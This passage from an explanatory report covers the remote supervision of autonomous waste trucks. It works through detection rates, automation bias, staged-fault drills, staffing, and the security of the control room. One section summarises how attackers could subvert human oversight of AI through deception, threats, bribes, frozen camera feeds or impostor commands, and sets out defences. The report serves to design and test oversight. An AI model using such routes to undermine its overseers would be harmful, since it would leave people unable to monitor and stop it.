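where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose one supervisor catches 40% of faults and stops 1% of normal manoeuvres, and another catches 70% and stops 6%. Both have a d′ of about 2.1. The second does not see danger any better, but acts on less evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that tests of accuracy, or of how often people agree with an AI, fail to reveal this difference.

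Tests can also measure automation bias. The EDPS recommends testing operators periodically without the system's help. The waste company could show supervisors recordings of yards, some with a false "yard clear" label and some with no label. If they spotted the crouching man 80% of the time without the label and 55% with it, the label would have lowered their detection rate by 25 percentage points.

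### An invented trial

In a hypothetical test, a manufacturer stages 200 faults in a simulator and on a closed track. The automation handles 180 of them, for instance by braking or stopping to ask for help. The remote supervisor catches 8 of the remaining 20 in time.

- Automation alone: 180 ÷ 200 = 90%
- Supervisor's detection rate: 8 ÷ 20 = 40%
- Combined rate: (180 + 8) ÷ 200 = 94%

The 94% detection rate in the brochure will be correct, but it would be 90% without the supervisor. A buyer who wants to know what the control room adds should ask what share of the faults missed by the automation the supervisor caught, and how many such faults there were. Here the supervisor caught 40% of only 20 faults, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. Narrowing that to ten points either way would take about 90 faults that the automation missed, and so more than 900 staged faults.

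Making the software miss people on purpose would be cheaper, because every fault would then reach the supervisor. But if the tester switches off pedestrian detection, many of the missed people will be standing in plain view. A working system is more likely to miss people who are crouching or half hidden, and the supervisor will also find them harder to see. Recordings of real misses are better material, if the manufacturer has enough of them.

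The supervisor's 8 catches also have to be weighed against any harm she caused. Suppose the trial included 2,000 ordinary manoeuvres and she needlessly stopped the truck in 40 of them, a wrong-intervention rate of 2%. Most needless stops only waste time. But if 8 of the 40 led to accidents as bad as the ones she prevented, such as a cyclist riding into the tailgate, she would have prevented no harm overall, even though the combined rate would still be 94%.

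Eight out of 40 is a lot, but in service a much smaller share would be enough to cancel the benefit of supervision, because ordinary manoeuvres vastly outnumber faults. Under the earlier assumption of 5,000 stops a day, with a real danger at one in 10,000, the fleet makes 1.25 million stops in 250 working days and meets 125 dangers. The automation handles 90% of them and leaves about 12, of which supervisors catch about 5. If supervisors also intervene needlessly at one ordinary stop in 1,000, that makes 1,250 needless interventions a year. If one in 250 of those injures somebody, they cause 5 injuries, which offsets the 5 dangers caught.

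This assumes the injuries are equally serious. If needless stops cause bruises and missed faults cause deaths, the supervisor is still well worth having. The calculation mainly shows that a trial that includes only faults can't establish whether supervision helps.

### Supervisors who expect the test

People who know they are being tested look harder than they would in the fourth hour of an ordinary shift. Staged faults also come far more often than real ones, which makes them easier to catch. Some things have the opposite effect, such as a simulated picture that gives fewer clues than a real street, but they are probably weaker. The 40% is therefore probably too high, so failing a drill is stronger evidence than passing one.

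Hiding the faults in ordinary shifts would help, but official advice conflicts on this. The EDPS advises organisations to plant anomalies regularly, as long as this doesn't affect individuals or impair the operators' work. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisory agency, would allow deliberate errors only in test environments, because in live use they could lead to a real error. That caution is clearly right for one of its examples, a system that proposes a wrong insulin dose to a doctor.

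A fleet operator can largely avoid the conflict by adding a simulated truck to the real ones on the supervisor's screen. It sends ordinary requests and occasionally has a fault, and its stop button halts only the simulation. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. However, a colleague has to cover the real trucks while the supervisor deals with the simulated one.

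Supervisors will soon learn that some faults are staged. With one staged fault per shift, each supervisor would meet about 50 for every real mistake she could correct, assuming, as before, that such a mistake occurs every ten weeks. The drills change the job by making apparent dangers common, and the EDPS lists planted anomalies as a way to keep operators attentive. The measured rate therefore describes the real control room fairly well only while the drills continue. If a company stages faults during the acceptance trial and drops them a month later, the rate no longer applies. Supervisors may also mistake a real danger for another drill, so nobody should tell them which faults were fake until the shift is over.

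The company should compare the drill results with real events. The EDPS suggests auditing a sample of the logs, for example 10%. In the invented fleet, a random tenth of the logs would contain only about one of the 12 dangers that the automation missed that year. Reviewers should therefore start with hard braking, minor collisions and residents' complaints.

### Protecting the control room

A supervisor who passes every drill can still fail if someone else controls what she sees. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that oversight gives attackers a new target. They analysed an abstract oversight system the way security engineers analyse software.

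Some of what needs protection is familiar, such as login details, correct data and a working connection. Ditz and colleagues add four things an overseer needs: knowledge of what the system is doing, the power to change it, control over her own actions, and the right intentions. An attacker can therefore target the overseer as well as the network, through deception, threats or bribes. The defences they recommend include encryption, monitoring for intruders, staff training, safe ways to report pressure, and independent teams that simulate attacks. They call this a minimum, and they didn't test it in a real control room.

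For the waste fleet, the most important defence is to limit what any remote command can do. A truck that rejects dangerous instructions, as German law requires, stays fairly safe even if an impostor sends them. Stop commands are harder to limit, because the EDPS wants operators to be able to halt an entire system without fear of reprisal, but an intruder with the same power could block streets all over the city. One reasonable compromise is to let one person stop the fleet, require two to restart it, and have each truck stop where others can pass if possible. The drills should also include a frozen camera picture, to measure how long supervisors take to notice it.

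### Who does what in the example fleet

The table gives one possible design. The planner is the person who decides routes, hours and speed limits before the trucks leave the depot.

| Function | Who does it, and why | Training | Staffing rule | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving between stops and emergency braking | Automation, because a remote person would react too late | All staff learn what the software tends to miss | Must be safe with nobody watching | A child-sized dummy steps out in front of a fully loaded truck |
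| Lifting bins and compacting | Loader, who can see where people's hands are | Lowering a stuck bin, freeing a trapped sleeve | One loader per truck, with no screen to watch | A colleague shouts "stop" during a lift |
| Entering yards, passing obstacles, restarting after a fault | Remote supervisor, because the truck can wait for an answer | The yards on the route, and practice on recorded misses | Two supervisors for ten trucks | A simulated truck fails to detect a man beside a skip |
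| Moving a truck that blocks the street | Loader, if nearby and licensed, because the supervisor can't drive it | An hour of driving every month | A licensed driver within a few minutes of every truck | A timed exercise with an ambulance |
| Setting routes, hours and speed limits | Planner, who has days to decide | Reading logs, local schools and events | Someone on call whenever trucks are out | A week of logs with a hidden pattern of hard braking near a school |

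AESIA's general advice is to have a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. That suits an insulin dose, but it would make emergency braking useless.

The staffing rule comes from the queue calculation, in which five trucks keep one supervisor busy about half the time. Pairing two supervisors lets one watch a reversing truck until it stops while the other takes new requests. *Introducing ROADS* cites earlier research on the question of how many extra operators a control room needs once one vehicle takes up somebody's full attention. This fleet needs at least one, and more in a storm. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, no side tasks during oversight, and rotation. The company could try six trucks per supervisor later, and keep the change only if the detection rate and the time to a safe state in the drills don't get worse.

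A loader and a supervisor can both stop the same truck, and each may assume the other will. Gaube and colleagues found this kind of problem when they applied their framework to hiring, where two official overseers risked leaving responsibility to each other. The waste company should require whoever sees a danger first to stop the truck without asking. After a collision, the truck should restart only once the loader has looked underneath and the supervisor has released it.

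The manufacturer should run the track and simulator tests before the sale, while it can still change the design. The city should then repeat the supervisor tests with the people, shifts and number of trucks that the waste company will use, since the manufacturer's own engineers will be better supervisors than most. An inspector with little time should personally choose a few faults, turn up unannounced and ask for the supervisors' own detection rate.

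The EDPS points out that a software update can make the supervisors' training obsolete, because the truck may now fail in different places. The company should repeat at least the tests that the update could affect. If the drills or logs show that supervisors often have to rescue the trucks, the EDPS advises keeping the system out of service until its makers have dealt with the risks, and hiring more supervisors would not be a substitute.
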